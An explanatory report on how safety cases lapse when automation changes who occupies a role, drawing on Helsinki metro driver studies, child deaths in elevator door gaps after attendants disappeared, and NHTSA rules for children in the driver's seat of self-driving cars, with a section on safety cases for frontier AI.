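# Safety cases that fail when automation changes who occupies a role

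## What a safety case is and how it depends on who fills a role

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and AI developers have taken up the idea since 2024. The stated use usually assumes the presence of a particular kind of person, such as a driver or attendant whom an employer has picked and trained. If automation removes that person, part of the argument can become false even if all the equipment works as well as before.

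Around 2010, Helsinki was planning to run its metro without drivers from 2014, with staff watching the trains from a control room. Researchers studied the drivers before the change and found, in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), that they did more than operate the train and its doors. Drivers also anticipated and reacted to events around the train, and passed information between the people who kept the metro running. The researchers concluded that full automation could raise safety issues if its planners did not account for this work. Any argument that the metro was safe with drivers aboard had depended on this work, whether or not anyone had written it down.

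In this report, a role is a position that a person can fill, such as driver or attendant, and its occupant is whoever fills it at a given moment. When automation removes the occupant, the role may stay empty, as it may on a driverless train. If a different group of people fills the role instead, we call that a change of occupants. For example, children rode alone in elevators that manufacturers had designed for attendants, and some of the children died.

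### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the usual British definition, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment matters as much as the application. For example, a safety case for a car on paved roads gives no reason to think the car is safe on a mountainside.

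One common way of laying out such a case goes by the name Claims, Argument, Evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it at the consultancy Adelard to write model safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, under a contract with a British defence research agency. The parts are easiest to see on an example, here an imaginary case for a metro line with drivers:

- A claim is an assertion about the system. The top claim might be that the line carries passengers at an acceptably low risk.
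- Evidence is the factual material underneath, such as brake tests, door trials and accident records.
- The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. It has to explain why good brakes, good doors and a workable evacuation plan add up to an acceptably safe line.
- The context describes the system and its setting: these trains, these platforms, this much traffic.
- An assumption is a claim that the writers assert without justifying it, for instance that somebody in the cab looks along the platform before the train leaves.

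A top claim is too vague to test directly, so writers break it into smaller claims and keep dividing those until a piece of evidence supports each one. Bloomfield and colleagues first split theirs into three claims: the safety requirements capture everything that matters, the system meets them when it enters service, and it continues to meet them afterwards.

The assumption about the occupant can enter at any of these points, which is one reason it is easy to miss. It may be in the context, where "the operator" is taken for granted, or in the evidence, if all the trial participants were trained staff. It is often in the safety measures themselves. Engineers distinguish controls designed into a machine from operational controls, which are procedures that a person carries out and whose effectiveness depends on that person. Bloomfield and colleagues note that operational controls become difficult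 when no human is directly in the loop. Remote monitoring might fill the gap, but it would probably need trained staff and might not work in every situation.

Bloomfield and colleagues set separate levels of acceptable risk for "involved" people, who deal with the system directly and can receive training, and for everyone else. They warn that removing the operator may blur the boundary between the two groups. For example, a child in what used to be the driver's seat is in the operator's place but is also an untrained member of the public. They advise that if an operator or end user has no specific training, both the safety case and the hazard analysis (the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm) should address this.

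A safety case is defined for a given application and environment, so when the occupants change, the old case no longer applies. A safety engineer could fairly say that this is not a flaw in the method. In practice, though, someone has to notice that the case has lapsed, and they are unlikely to notice if the document never named the occupant as a condition. If the document says "A trained adult attendant is present on every trip", a reviewer can check each year whether that is still true.

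### What an operator does besides the task

A human operator's work has roughly three functions. The first is the task itself. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), an earlier paper from the Helsinki project, describes a metro driver's task as accelerating, braking, and opening and closing the doors. The second is recovery, which means responding when something fails, such as by freeing a jammed door, calling for help, or leading people out of a stalled train. The third is gatekeeping, which means keeping unsuitable people out or watching over them. An attendant does this by telling a small child to wait for a parent, and a driver does it by holding the train when a drunk passenger is swaying at the platform edge. Job descriptions often leave out gatekeeping, and some of it may need no action, because people behave differently when a responsible adult is present.

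Automation projects usually aim to replace the first function, the task itself, because it is visible and engineers can specify and measure it. The gains can be large. On railways, automatic protection systems have removed much of the risk of trains running past stop signals, and automatic operation lets trains follow one another more closely than human drivers can. But if a project's targets cover only the task, it can meet them all and still lose the recovery and gatekeeping functions.

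The Helsinki work is the most direct evidence for this, but it is modest. *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* (Karvonen, 2019) reports that the researchers interviewed 12 drivers and traffic controllers, watched four drivers at work, and then asked the participants to comment on video and pictures from the earlier sessions. A small analysis of the metro's logs gave some idea of which exceptional situations would recur most often on an automated line. The metro organisation had picked the participants in advance, and the 2010 paper acknowledges that so few observations may have affected the results. The trains also still had drivers, so the study predicts problems and does not count accidents. It supports the three functions unevenly. Reacting to events around the train is close to recovery, but the published findings show gatekeeping less clearly, although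 a driver who watches the surroundings also watches the people in them.

The study does show fairly well that the official description of the job left too much out, and that a few weeks of interviews and observation could fill in some of what was missing. That is useful because the lost functions can be restored. *Automation Myth #1* reports that metro drivers in Nuremberg retrained as service staff who advise passengers, keep watch in the stations, and step in quickly on the spot when the automated trains have problems. The computer took over the driving, while much of the recovery work and probably some of the gatekeeping moved from the cab to the platform.

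### How a safer machine can raise the average risk

Suppose that a project drops gatekeeping, and that the new machine really is better at the task. Whether the system as a whole becomes safer then depends on who uses it. The average risk is the sum, over all groups of users, of each group's share of the uses times that group's risk per use:

average risk = (share₁ × risk₁) + (share₂ × risk₂) + …

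The shares add up to 1. The following figures are invented and describe no real machine. With an operator present, a machine causes 2 injuries per million uses. The owner automates it, and the risk to adults halves, to 1 per million. With nobody there to stop them, children begin to use it alone. Lone children now account for 5% of uses, and they suffer 40 injuries per million. The new average is

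0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 injuries per million uses.

That is nearly 50% more than before, even though the machine is twice as safe for adults. Children account for 5% of the uses and about two-thirds of the injuries.

To find the break-even point, write c for the children's share and set the new average equal to the old one:

(1 − c) × 1 + c × 40 = 2, so 39c = 1 and c = 1/39, or about 2.6%.

If lone children account for more than about one in 39 uses, automation has made the system more dangerous on average. Making the machine even safer for adults would not help much. Even if it never injured an adult, lone children at 5% of uses would still produce 0.05 × 40 = 2 injuries per million uses, the same rate as before automation.

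The break-even share depends heavily on the guess about children's risk. At 10 injuries per million it rises to 1/9, about 11%, and at 100 per million it drops to 1/99, about 1%. The designer can learn almost nothing about either the share or the risk from the accident records, because hardly any child uses the machine alone while the operator is doing the job. A trial with adult volunteers would not help, because it would only measure the adult rate of 1 injury per million. Records about children in general could also mislead, because the designer needs the risk for children on their own, and some children presumably used the old machine with the operator beside them. Their injuries are already part of the original 2 per million.

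The average risk could be acceptable while some users face a much higher one. With a 2% share of lone children, the new average is 1.78, which is lower than the old figure, but each of those children still runs forty times the adult risk on every use. Most people would want to know that before approving the machine. Separate risk limits for different groups, like those of Bloomfield and colleagues, are meant to reveal such differences.

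### Two failures that look similar

When an automated system hurts someone, the formula helps distinguish a change in who fills a role from two more familiar explanations.

One problem is that the human operator is still there but has lost skill or attention. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich's *Automation in Railway* describes how this can happen at Grade of Automation 2, a fairly low level on the railway industry's scale, where staff have fewer active tasks and mostly monitor the equipment, which people do badly over long stretches. The other problem, a change of occupant, is possible only where the trained person has gone, as at grades 3 and 4, where the train drives itself and there is no driver in the cab. The two problems can also occur together, because the higher grades introduce a remote train operator, who may be watching a screen far away while someone unsuitable is near the train.

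The other explanation is that the machine does the task badly, for example by braking late or failing to see a pedestrian. Much of the evidence in a safety case for an autonomous vehicle addresses this possibility. One of Bloomfield and colleagues' sample claims is that a tracking system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Such a figure is useful evidence about the sensor but gives no information about who is sitting in the vehicle.

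In the formula, lost skill and machine error raise the risk to the groups who already use the system, while a change of occupants alters each group's share. The total can then be wrong even if every risk figure in the original analysis is accurate, because the shares describe an earlier population.

The difference matters because the remedies barely overlap. Refresher training suits an operator who is out of practice but does nothing where there is no operator. Better sensors help when the machine fails to detect a hazard. If a ten-year-old is now alone in a place that once had an attendant, the deployer has to keep the child out, put somebody back to watch, or make the machine safe for ten-year-olds. An investigator can tell the three problems apart by imagining the original operator back beside the new machine, alert and in practice. If the accident would still have happened, the machine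 is the likely cause. If not, the investigator next needs to find out whether a trained person was in the role that day.

### From nuclear plants to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Railway and aviation regulators also rely on it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued for extending the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their definition keeps the old condition that the system must be safe enough "in a given operational context". The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

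Adoption is still partial. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.) OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. The Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Someone who did not write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, the training team replies, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

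Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases so far focus on the decision to deploy, and treat a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at that point. In older industries, the safety case starts with the first design decisions and stays open until the system retires. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the late start by having the argument begin during training.

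For changes in who fills a role, the period after release matters more than the training run, when the people around a model are mostly the developer's own staff. After release, the users can change even if the model doesn't. A coding tool used at first by professional programmers may, a year later, have many users who cannot read the code it writes. A safety case that closes on release day has no step for detecting this. OpenAI's rule about pausing when a new problem threatens the case is the right kind of mechanism, and a shift in who uses a model could count as such a problem, but the developer would first have to track who the users are.

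## Elevators built for attendants and used by children

Many small passenger elevators built before the 1950s had a hinged landing door and a collapsible gate on the car. An attendant rode in the car and worked both. Push buttons later made the attendant unnecessary, so children could ride alone. Some got caught in the space between the door and the gate, and the car crushed them when it moved. In 1931, Otis Elevator Company patented a part that fills this space, but manufacturers were still recalling elevators over the same hazard in 2022.

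### How a child gets trapped

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household product safety, described the sequence in a legal complaint that appeared in the Federal Register as *Thyssenkrupp Access Corp* (2021). The complaint concerns home elevators, but older ones with hinged doors trap children in much the same way:

1. The car is standing at the child's floor, so the landing door is unlocked. The child opens it and faces the closed gate of the car.
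2. The child steps into the space in front of the gate, and the landing door closes behind.
3. Somebody on another floor presses the call button. A device called an interlock then locks the landing door while the car is running.
4. The car moves and crushes the child against the structure of the shaft, or the child falls into the shaft. A parent outside usually cannot open the door.

The interlock stops people from opening a door onto an empty shaft and lets the car move only when the doors are closed. In this accident, the doors are closed with a child standing between them. The circuit does not detect the child, so the interlock locks the child in even though it is working correctly.

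Whether a small child fits in the gap depends mainly on head size. CPSC staff examined this in a 2017 technical review, which Mauro Carneiro, president of the manufacturer that the CPSC later sued, attached to the *Declaration of Mauro Carneiro* (2021). Among children aged two to three and a half, the narrowest head was 4.7 inches across. If the gap is 4 inches, the landing door will not close with such a child in it, so the car cannot leave. If the gap is 5 inches, the door can close with the smallest of these children inside.

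Folding accordion doors, which manufacturers introduced on home elevators in the early 1990s, make the space deeper. An installer who measures 5 inches to the peaks of the folds may leave 7.5 inches in the valleys, and the door also flexes slightly when a child leans on it. The CPSC complaint mentions trapped children as old as 16.

### What the attendant did

The Houston Press reported in 2003 that when these elevators were new, an attendant opened and closed the doors and helped prevent accidents. When somebody rang from another floor, the car stayed where it was until the attendant, who worked the controls from inside, had shut the doors and set it moving. Working the doors also kept children out of the gap between them, because a child could be there when the car moved only if the attendant had closed one door in front of the child and the other behind.

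Push-button control split the attendant's job between people. The child handles the doors, and someone on another floor, who can't see the child or the gap, starts the car by pressing the call button. In 2014, two safety groups and a law firm petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory standard. Their petition, one of Carneiro's exhibits, lists early cases from newspapers. In one, from San Francisco in 1958, a three-year-old girl ran ahead to press the elevator button for her babysitter. The outer door closed behind her, someone on another floor called the car, and it killed her.

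Otis had linked the hazard to push buttons by 1943. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Elevator Design Hazard That's Been Killing Children for Decades* (2013) quotes an internal memo from that year by its general service manager. Some owners had fitted a sloping shield at the bottom of the landing door, but a child could still get into the space behind the door by hanging from the door hardware. The manager wrote that on an automatic elevator, "any person pressing a button at the time" would then cause a serious accident.

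The engineers who wrote the national elevator code also treated automatic elevators differently. Filippone and Koshak, two elevator specialists who have served on the code's committees, trace the history of its rules in *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety* (2014). The first edition, in 1921, allowed a ledge 4 inches deep behind the landing door on any passenger elevator. In 1931 the committee cut this to 1 inch for swinging doors on new automatic elevators, and told owners of existing ones to fill in anything deeper than 1.5 inches. In 1937, again for automatic elevators, it cut the ledge to half an inch and set a maximum of 4 inches between a swinging landing door and the car gate. The committee most likely thought the space was more dangerous without an attendant in the car to watch it.

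None of this evidence measures how much protection attendants gave. There seem to be no published accident rates for the same elevators with and without attendants, and attendants presumably made mistakes too. The argument rests on the mechanism, which is fairly strong here because it is hard to see how the San Francisco accident could have happened with an alert attendant in the car. But a narrower gap would also have prevented it. Massachusetts has limited the gap to 3 inches since 1955, which is narrow enough to keep out all but the smallest infants without an attendant. The gap was a defect from the start, and it became much more dangerous when the attendant left.

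### Otis's warnings and where they come from

Otis wrote to its customers about the gap in 1932, a year after the patent. By 1943 its managers worried that buildings had changed hands or that owners had ignored the letter. In 1950 the general service manager again noted recent accidents. A 1963 memo reported more liability claims and suggested surveying all Otis elevators under service contract that had substandard safety conditions, including the gap.

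The public knows about these memos mostly because of plaintiffs' lawyers. Judith Rodner represented the family of Shakarr Burwell, a boy who died in a Newark elevator in 1986, and kept the Otis documents from that case in her basement. Terry Garmey, who represented another family after a death in 2001, found her by telephoning lawyers who had once asked a trial lawyers' association about elevator cases. The petition's only source for the 1950 and 1963 memos is an account of a speech by Garmey. According to Garmey, Otis also intentionally destroyed a hard drive holding 70 years of records. Otis's lawyers declined to comment to reporters at the time, so Otis's side is largely missing.

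The central fact doesn't depend on the later memos, whose wording deserves some caution because lawyers select the most damaging papers. The patent is a public record, and Otis told another manufacturer in a December 2003 letter that accidents on swinging-door elevators had included "the deaths of numerous children".

### From four inches to five

Sources give different dates for the first 4-inch limit, partly because they refer to different rules. The 1937 rule covered automatic passenger elevators in general. For private homes, Filippone and Koshak cite a 1953 code, while the petition and Safety Research & Strategies give 1955. The petition's source is a code document dated June 15 of that year. These sources agree that the limit was 4 inches and lasted until about 1981.

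By 1981, measurements of small children had been available for a decade. That year the code committee raised the limit on the space between the doors in private homes by an inch, to 5 inches. It also allowed a ledge 3 inches deep, six times the 1937 maximum. Filippone and Koshak found no documented reason for the deeper ledge, and lawyers who later sued over an injury found none for the extra inch.

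Accordion doors then made things worse. Manufacturers apparently introduced them to stop passengers from putting a hand through the bars of a moving gate. The doors prevented that, but they weren't flat, and installers kept measuring only to the nearest point, which missed the extra space in the folds.

### Tucker Smith and the retrofits

On August 23, 2001, eight-year-old Tucker Smith and his twin sister wanted to ride the elevator at a hotel in Bethel, Maine, to surprise their father upstairs. Canfield reported for the Associated Press in *Child deaths blamed on elevator flaw* (2002) that Tucker stepped in front of the gate and the outer door closed behind him. A maid on the second floor then pressed the call button. The gap between the door and the gate of the 1929 Otis elevator was 7.5 inches, but Maine law allowed only 4. State inspectors found 18 deficiencies.

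In 1995, Otis had sent owners more than 40,000 letters recommending space guards, boxlike inserts that bolt to the back of the landing door. Tucker's father told the Houston Press that nobody ordered one. The family's $3 million settlement required Otis to run a new campaign and supply the guards free. Otis expected to install about 100, but within eight months owners had ordered nearly 4,000. The new campaign also told Tucker's story, so price may not explain the whole difference.

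Otis also wrote to other manufacturers. According to the CPSC's complaint, Otis sent a warning in 2003 to National Wheel-O-Vator, which made elevators for private houses.

### Houses that never had an attendant

Private houses had never had elevator attendants. Manufacturers took a door arrangement from commercial buildings and put it in homes, where only a parent, often in another room, could guard the door. This was the second time the design's occupants had changed. Parents usually did not know there was a danger, because the landing door looked like every other door in the hall.

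On Christmas Eve 2010, three-year-old Jacob Helvey tried to follow his mother when she went upstairs for a moment, and shut himself between the doors of the home elevator. His parents did not let him play in it, and he had never ridden it alone. The gap between the doors was about 5 inches at the peaks of the accordion door and 7.5 inches at the valleys. His mother heard a commotion below and called the elevator to go down and check. The car pinned him for about ten minutes and left him with permanent brain damage. National Wheel-O-Vator had made the elevator in 2007, four years after Otis's warning.

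Visitors bring children the household did not plan for. Frankel's *Another child crushed by home elevator after US regulators decided against safety recall* describes how four-year-old Kaleb Rice was trapped by the elevator at his grandfather's house in Utah during a family Thanksgiving in 2019. The house had an elevator because his grandmother could not use some of her limbs. Kaleb escaped serious injury. The risk is harder to manage in vacation rentals, because guests may never have seen a home elevator and any warning letter goes to the owner. A seven-year-old died in a home elevator at a North Carolina rental in 2021.

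### What the regulator did

The CPSC opened an investigation in 2013, after a report of the Helvey accident. Thyssenkrupp Access had bought National Wheel-O-Vator in 2008 and left the US home elevator market in 2012. It responded to the investigation with an information campaign and an offer to pay a quarter of the cost of a space guard. The CPSC closed the file in June 2014. By the agency's later count, the company distributed about 422 guards for at least 16,872 elevators, or about one for every forty, although a house needs a guard at each landing.

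The petitioners asked in 2014 for a mandatory 4-inch limit and a recall of existing elevators. The commissioners voted 4–1 in 2017 to deny the petition. Stevenson (2017), the agency's secretary, explained in the denial letter that the code committee had just restored the 4-inch limit in the 2016 edition of the code. The new rule is a good one. The space between a swinging landing door and a folding car door must be too small at every point for a 4-inch ball, and the folding door may bend no more than three-quarters of an inch under 75 pounds of force.

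But it applied only to new elevators. The agency's procedures did not allow a petition to ask for a recall, so the commissioners never voted on the existing ones. Elliot Kaye, who had voted with the majority, met several of the families in April 2019 and called for free repairs in his *Statement of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Deadly Hazard Associated with Residential Elevators* (2019). That August the agency issued a public warning, *Protect Children from a Deadly Gap between Doors of Home Elevators* (2019), which advised owners to measure the gap and, if in doubt, lock the elevator. The Rice accident happened three months later.

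Stronger action began with an Otis recall in December 2020. In July 2021 the CPSC sued Thyssenkrupp Access to force a recall and urged Airbnb and other rental platforms to require owners to disable their elevators until they were inspected. Three more companies recalled about 69,300 elevators in January 2022, according to the Miami Herald's *What deadly danger to children caused three companies to recall 69,000 elevators?* Thyssenkrupp Access settled that September and agreed to recall about 16,800 elevators, with free inspections and guards. By then the CPSC counted more than 100,000 elevators recalled in two years, though one manufacturer, Waupaca, was still refusing to issue a recall.

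Home elevator doors are still a problem. Consumer Alerts Tracker lists a recall of a landing-door lock that Residential Elevators sold until March 2026, but the recall is for a fault involving falls and other injuries, not for the gap.

### Whose fault the gap was

Thyssenkrupp Access argued in its *Memorandum in Support of Respondent's Motion to Dismiss* (2021) that it had supplied parts, while builders had hung the landing doors and so set the width of the gap. It added that the code had allowed a 5-inch gap throughout the years it sold elevators, and that the CPSC had looked at the matter in 2014 and 2017 without finding a defect.

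CPSC staff acknowledged in 2017 that the elevator manufacturer generally does not supply the landing door, and builders like to set it flush with the wall, which widens the gap between the doors. But installers were following instructions. According to the CPSC's complaint, the materials for the Helvey elevator told the installer to measure 5 inches to the outside of the accordion door. An engineer working for the Helveys' lawyers built a copy to the manufacturer's design and found that the gap was 7.5 inches when measured into the door's folds, which left room for children. Filippone and Koshak think the code plainly meant the gap to be measured to the deepest point, while CPSC staff found no rule on how to measure it. If the code was unclear, the manufacturer's drawings mattered even more. The case settled without a final ruling on these arguments.

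Owners bear more of the blame in the Bethel case, where the gap was illegal. Defendants have also blamed the child's own conduct, with some success. The jury in the Burwell case found the boy 40 percent responsible for his death. This argument is weak in engineering terms. Designers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use they did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. A child who opens an unlocked door and steps in is a clear example, and Otis had been predicting it since the 1930s.

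### How many children

Nobody knows how many children have died in these gaps. The published figures cover different buildings and years, and some mix deaths with injuries. The 2014 petition gave the largest figure, and the CPSC staff who reviewed it gave the smallest. The agency's 2021 warning gave a broader total for home elevators.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
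| Otis, in a New Jersey lawsuit | Children killed or severely injured in southern New York and New Jersey | 1983–1993 | 34 |
| Canfield | Children killed in old swinging-door elevators | 1976–2002 | At least 9 |
| 2014 petition | Children killed, in any building | "Since 1967" | At least 55 |
| Stevenson | Deaths in home elevators that might involve the gap | 1981–2016 | 5 |
| CPSC | Deaths in home elevators from any cause | 1981–2019 | 22 |

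The figure of 55 is unreliable. It appears to add Otis's figure of 34, 16 deaths from 1947 to 1963, and five recent deaths. That would count injured children as dead and include deaths from before 1967. CPSC staff also found that at least 13 of the 16 incidents described in the petition either did not happen in home elevators or did not match the hazard. Nine happened in other kinds of building. These findings weakened the case for a home elevator rule, but they are not evidence against the older problem in apartment houses and hotels.

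Otis's count of 34 is probably the most reliable, because a defendant had little reason to exaggerate it. But it became public through the opposing lawyers, and it does not separate deaths from injuries. None of the counts includes the number of rides children took alone, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk per ride.

### Why a cheap fix took decades

CPSC staff found space guards on sale for about $90 in 2017, when a home elevator cost at least $15,000. But getting them onto elevators already in use was difficult. The Bethel elevator was 72 years old when it killed Tucker Smith. Manufacturers knew about the hazard but often did not know who owned their elevators, and the owners were unaware of the danger. Thyssenkrupp Access asked its dealers to pass on a warning, but according to lawsuit documents that Frankel describes, no dealer reported sending it or getting a reply.

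The code changed slowly and did not bind anyone by itself. From 2005, a minority on the home elevator committee argued for going back to 4 inches. One member, a Michigan safety official, said that accidents in the gap had been deadly. The majority replied that the 5-inch dimension "has been in the standard for many years". Manufacturers, dealers and installers held seats on the committee, and a stricter rule would have raised questions about the safety of elevators they had already sold. Even after the 2016 edition, each state could decide which version to adopt, if any. The CPSC wrote to every governor in 2019, but the letter to Utah's governor never reached the state's elevator safety office, which had no authority over home elevators.

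Poor reporting made it easier to put off a decision. Courts sealed documents, and families settled quietly. Garmey said that many of the earlier victims were poor, minority children in run-down buildings, and that their deaths drew little attention. Federal law also restricts what the CPSC can disclose about a manufacturer's product. *A Compliance Investigation on Home Elevators* (2013) describes how Safety Research & Strategies asked almost daily for six weeks before the agency would confirm that it was investigating.

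In 2017 Matt Reber pulled his two-year-old daughter out of the elevator gap in a rented beach house in North Carolina. He later filed a report on the CPSC's website for dangerous products, but the agency rejected it because he did not know who had made the elevator and had left that field blank.

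## The driver's seat when no one has to drive

Regulators mostly dealt with the elevator gap after children had died in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US federal safety standards for cars, raised a similar problem with self-driving cars in advance. It pointed out in 2020 that a child might sit in the driver's seat once nobody had to drive. In 2022 it changed its crash standards for cars without steering wheels. For cars that can drive themselves but keep the wheel, it proposed a rule, then postponed the matter for more research after a serious objection.

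### How the two front seats differed

The main standard here is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 (FMVSS 208), which covers seat belts, air bags and frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), the notice that announced the new rule, the standard previously required the same crash protection for adults in both front seats. Laboratories checked this by crashing cars with adult-sized dummies in them.

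The seats differed in how they protected children. A front air bag can seriously injure or kill a small child who is sitting too close when it inflates. In the right front seat, manufacturers therefore had to use one of two protections, or combine them:

- With suppression, the car detects a small child, for example with a weight sensor in the seat, and turns the air bag off. Laboratories test this with child dummies in child seats, and again with unrestrained child dummies that sit, kneel, stand or lie on the seat.
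- With low-risk deployment, the air bag still inflates, but in a way that is less likely to hurt a child. The laboratory puts an unbelted child dummy against the instrument panel and sets off the air bag.

On the driver's side, the laboratory set off the air bag against a dummy the size of a very small woman (about 95% of women are larger) and never put a child dummy in that seat. Engineers had also tuned the force of the driver's air bag, and how far the steering column may move backward in a crash, to suit adults.

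In its proposal, NHTSA (2020) wrote that the person in the driver's seat of a traditional car is "all but guaranteed to be an adult". This is because a five-year-old cannot drive, and the law stops most older children from trying. When a computer takes over the driving, neither of these reasons keeps children out of the seat, even though no designer decided to change who could sit there.

### Cars without a steering wheel

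If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, the left front seat is just another passenger seat. NHTSA noted that there would be no controls to discourage a child from sitting there. The agency advises parents to put children under 13 in the back and expected to keep advising this, but it didn't rely on parents following the advice. Its 2020 proposal describes children in what used to be the driver's seat as a "likely eventuality".

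NHTSA responded mainly by changing definitions. Under its 2022 rule, a seat counts as a driver's seat only if the person in it has immediate access to manually operated driving controls. Any other front seat is a passenger seat, and a left front passenger seat must meet the requirements that already applied to the right one. Laboratories test the left seat with mirror-image versions of the right-seat tests, including those that use child dummies.

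A passenger seat needs a lap belt that locks, so that a parent can fasten a child seat tightly. The old standard exempted the driver's seat, since nobody would install a child seat there. Safe Ride News, a child-safety publisher, commented that the exemption no longer made sense for a seat without controls, and NHTSA agreed.

The other requirement was a separate indicator for each front air bag, to show when the car has turned it off. General Motors and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked to use a single indicator for both seats. NHTSA would accept one unit that showed the state of each air bag, but not one light for both. A parent needs to know that the air bag in front of the child is off, and an adult in the other seat needs to know that theirs is working.

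NHTSA also considered that designers might move the front seats toward the middle of the car, where the old standard required only a lap belt. It decided to keep two fully protected front seats wherever technically feasible. It made an exception for seats side by side in the middle with no seat next to a door. Only one of those needs an air bag, because two air bags that close together might interfere with each other.

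This part of the problem was fairly easy to solve because carmakers already had the equipment. NHTSA found no technical reason why a right-side design could not be used on the left, and saw no need for further research. It estimated that the rule would save about $995 per vehicle, because leaving out the steering controls saves more than the extra left-side equipment costs. Most of the 45 comments supported the proposal.

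The main complaint, made by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, was that fully self-driving cars did not yet exist and that NHTSA should work on technology for ordinary cars first. This was reasonable in 2020, but acting early also made the rule cheap, because NHTSA could change the definition before manufacturers had built large numbers of cars with an unprotected left seat. Elevator companies, by contrast, had to find the owners of machines that were decades old.

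The rule's mirroring makes the left front seat only as safe for a child as the right one, and neither is a good place for a child. In its *Comment on Occupant Protection for ADS* (2020), the Center for Auto Safety warned that everyone in the front row, whatever their age, faces a substantial risk of injury in frontal and side collisions.

It also does not replace anything else the driver did, as a dispute about school buses showed. The Center for Auto Safety wanted NHTSA to leave school buses out of the rule because their drivers also look after children getting on and off, keep order during the trip, and lead evacuations. These are the recovery and gatekeeping roles described earlier for metro drivers. NHTSA replied that it was only updating the wording of crash standards and does not regulate how anyone operates a school bus. States and school districts could still buy buses with drivers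 and keep their own rules on supervision. NHTSA was right about the law, but this meant that the agency that noticed the change in the driver's seat had no power over the supervision that might be lost with the driver.

### Cars that keep the wheel

A dual-mode vehicle, which can make a whole trip with or without a human driver, is the harder case. If its controls are always in place, the left front seat is legally a driver's seat even while the computer is driving, so the protections for children do not apply. But a parent could put a child there, or an older child could climb in.

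The 2022 rule leaves four situations:

| Design of the car | Status of the left front seat | Child air bag protection | Lockable belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional car | Driver's seat | Not required | Not required |
| Self-driving, no controls | Passenger seat | Required | Required |
| Dual-mode, controls fold away | Passenger seat while the controls are stowed | Required | Required |
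| Dual-mode, controls always in place | Driver's seat | Not required | Not required |

NHTSA deliberately left out the lockable belt in the last case because it thought a belt made for child seats might lead parents to think the seat was suitable for one.

Dual-mode cars could become common. NHTSA based its cost estimates on a scenario in which annual sales of driverless cars reach 5.8 million by 2050, most of them for private use. It then tested an alternative in which 30% of the buyers, about 1.7 million a year, choose dual-mode cars instead. These are assumptions, not forecasts, but they are plausible because many people who buy a self-driving car will probably want to be able to drive it.

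In 2020 NHTSA called the risk to a child behind the controls of such a car "both foreseeable and unacceptable". It proposed that the car should be unable to move if two conditions were both true:

1. The car's sensors classify the person in the driver's seat as a child, using the same tests that decide when a passenger air bag turns off.
2. The car is in a state that does not require a driver.

Laboratories would have tested this "motion suppression" with three dummies, representing children aged 12 months, 3 years and 6 years. A technician would put a dummy in the driver's seat, switch the car to driverless operation and try to make the car move. The car would pass if it stayed still. Many commenters thought NHTSA meant to use only the 12-month-old dummy, perhaps because the proposal printed the draft text for that dummy as its example.

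Under the proposal, a machine would have kept a self-driving car from moving with a small child in the driver's seat. A conventional car doesn't need this safeguard because someone has to drive it, and a small child can't.

### Who wanted what

Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Johns Hopkins University and several others supported the ban on motion. The Center for Auto Safety wanted to go further and have the car come to a safe stop if a child got into the driver's seat during a trip. The center and Safe Ride News also asked for a test with a dummy representing a 10-year-old, which would have covered children old enough to climb into the front by themselves.

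The companies mostly agreed there was a problem but wanted other solutions. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, suggested it might be feasible to give the driver's seat of a dual-mode car the same air bag protections as the right front seat. GM said it would support this approach. The Alliance agreed that such protections should apply wherever a child could sit in front of an air bag, but argued that NHTSA should address whether a car may move separately from a crash standard, because that question concerns the car's operation.

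Ford's comment was the most useful, because it separated two dangers. The first is that a crash hurts the child, and Ford proposed giving children in the driver's seat the same level of protection as in the passenger seat. The second is that the child grabs the wheel and accidentally takes over the driving. An air bag would help with this only after the child had caused a crash. Ford suggested that the car could ignore the steering wheel while driving itself with a child in the seat.

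The strongest objection came from disability groups. The National Disability Rights Network told NHTSA that a car's sensors would not distinguish a child from an adult of similar height and weight, so the car would not move for some short adults. The group called this discrimination, and other disability groups shared the concern.

### Why NHTSA dropped the ban

In the 2022 rule, NHTSA decided not to adopt motion suppression for the time being. It knew of no production-ready sensor that could tell a child of six or younger from an adult of the same size or smaller, and no test for whether a sensor could do this.

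This was an obstacle even though cars already used similar sensors to turn off passenger air bags, because a mistake has different consequences in the two cases. If the sensor mistakes a small woman in the passenger seat for a child, her air bag turns off and a light comes on. She loses some protection, but she has a seat belt and still gets where she is going. If the same mistake stops the car, she can't use it from that seat.

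Few adults are as small as a six-year-old, so an accurate sensor would probably stop the car for very few of them. But it would stop the car for those same adults on every trip, and some of them may find ordinary cars hard to drive and so have the most to gain from automation. The 10-year-old dummy would have made this worse, because a 10-year-old is much closer in size to a small adult. Any size limit that catches more older children also shuts out more adults, and how to weigh the two errors depends on how often each would happen.

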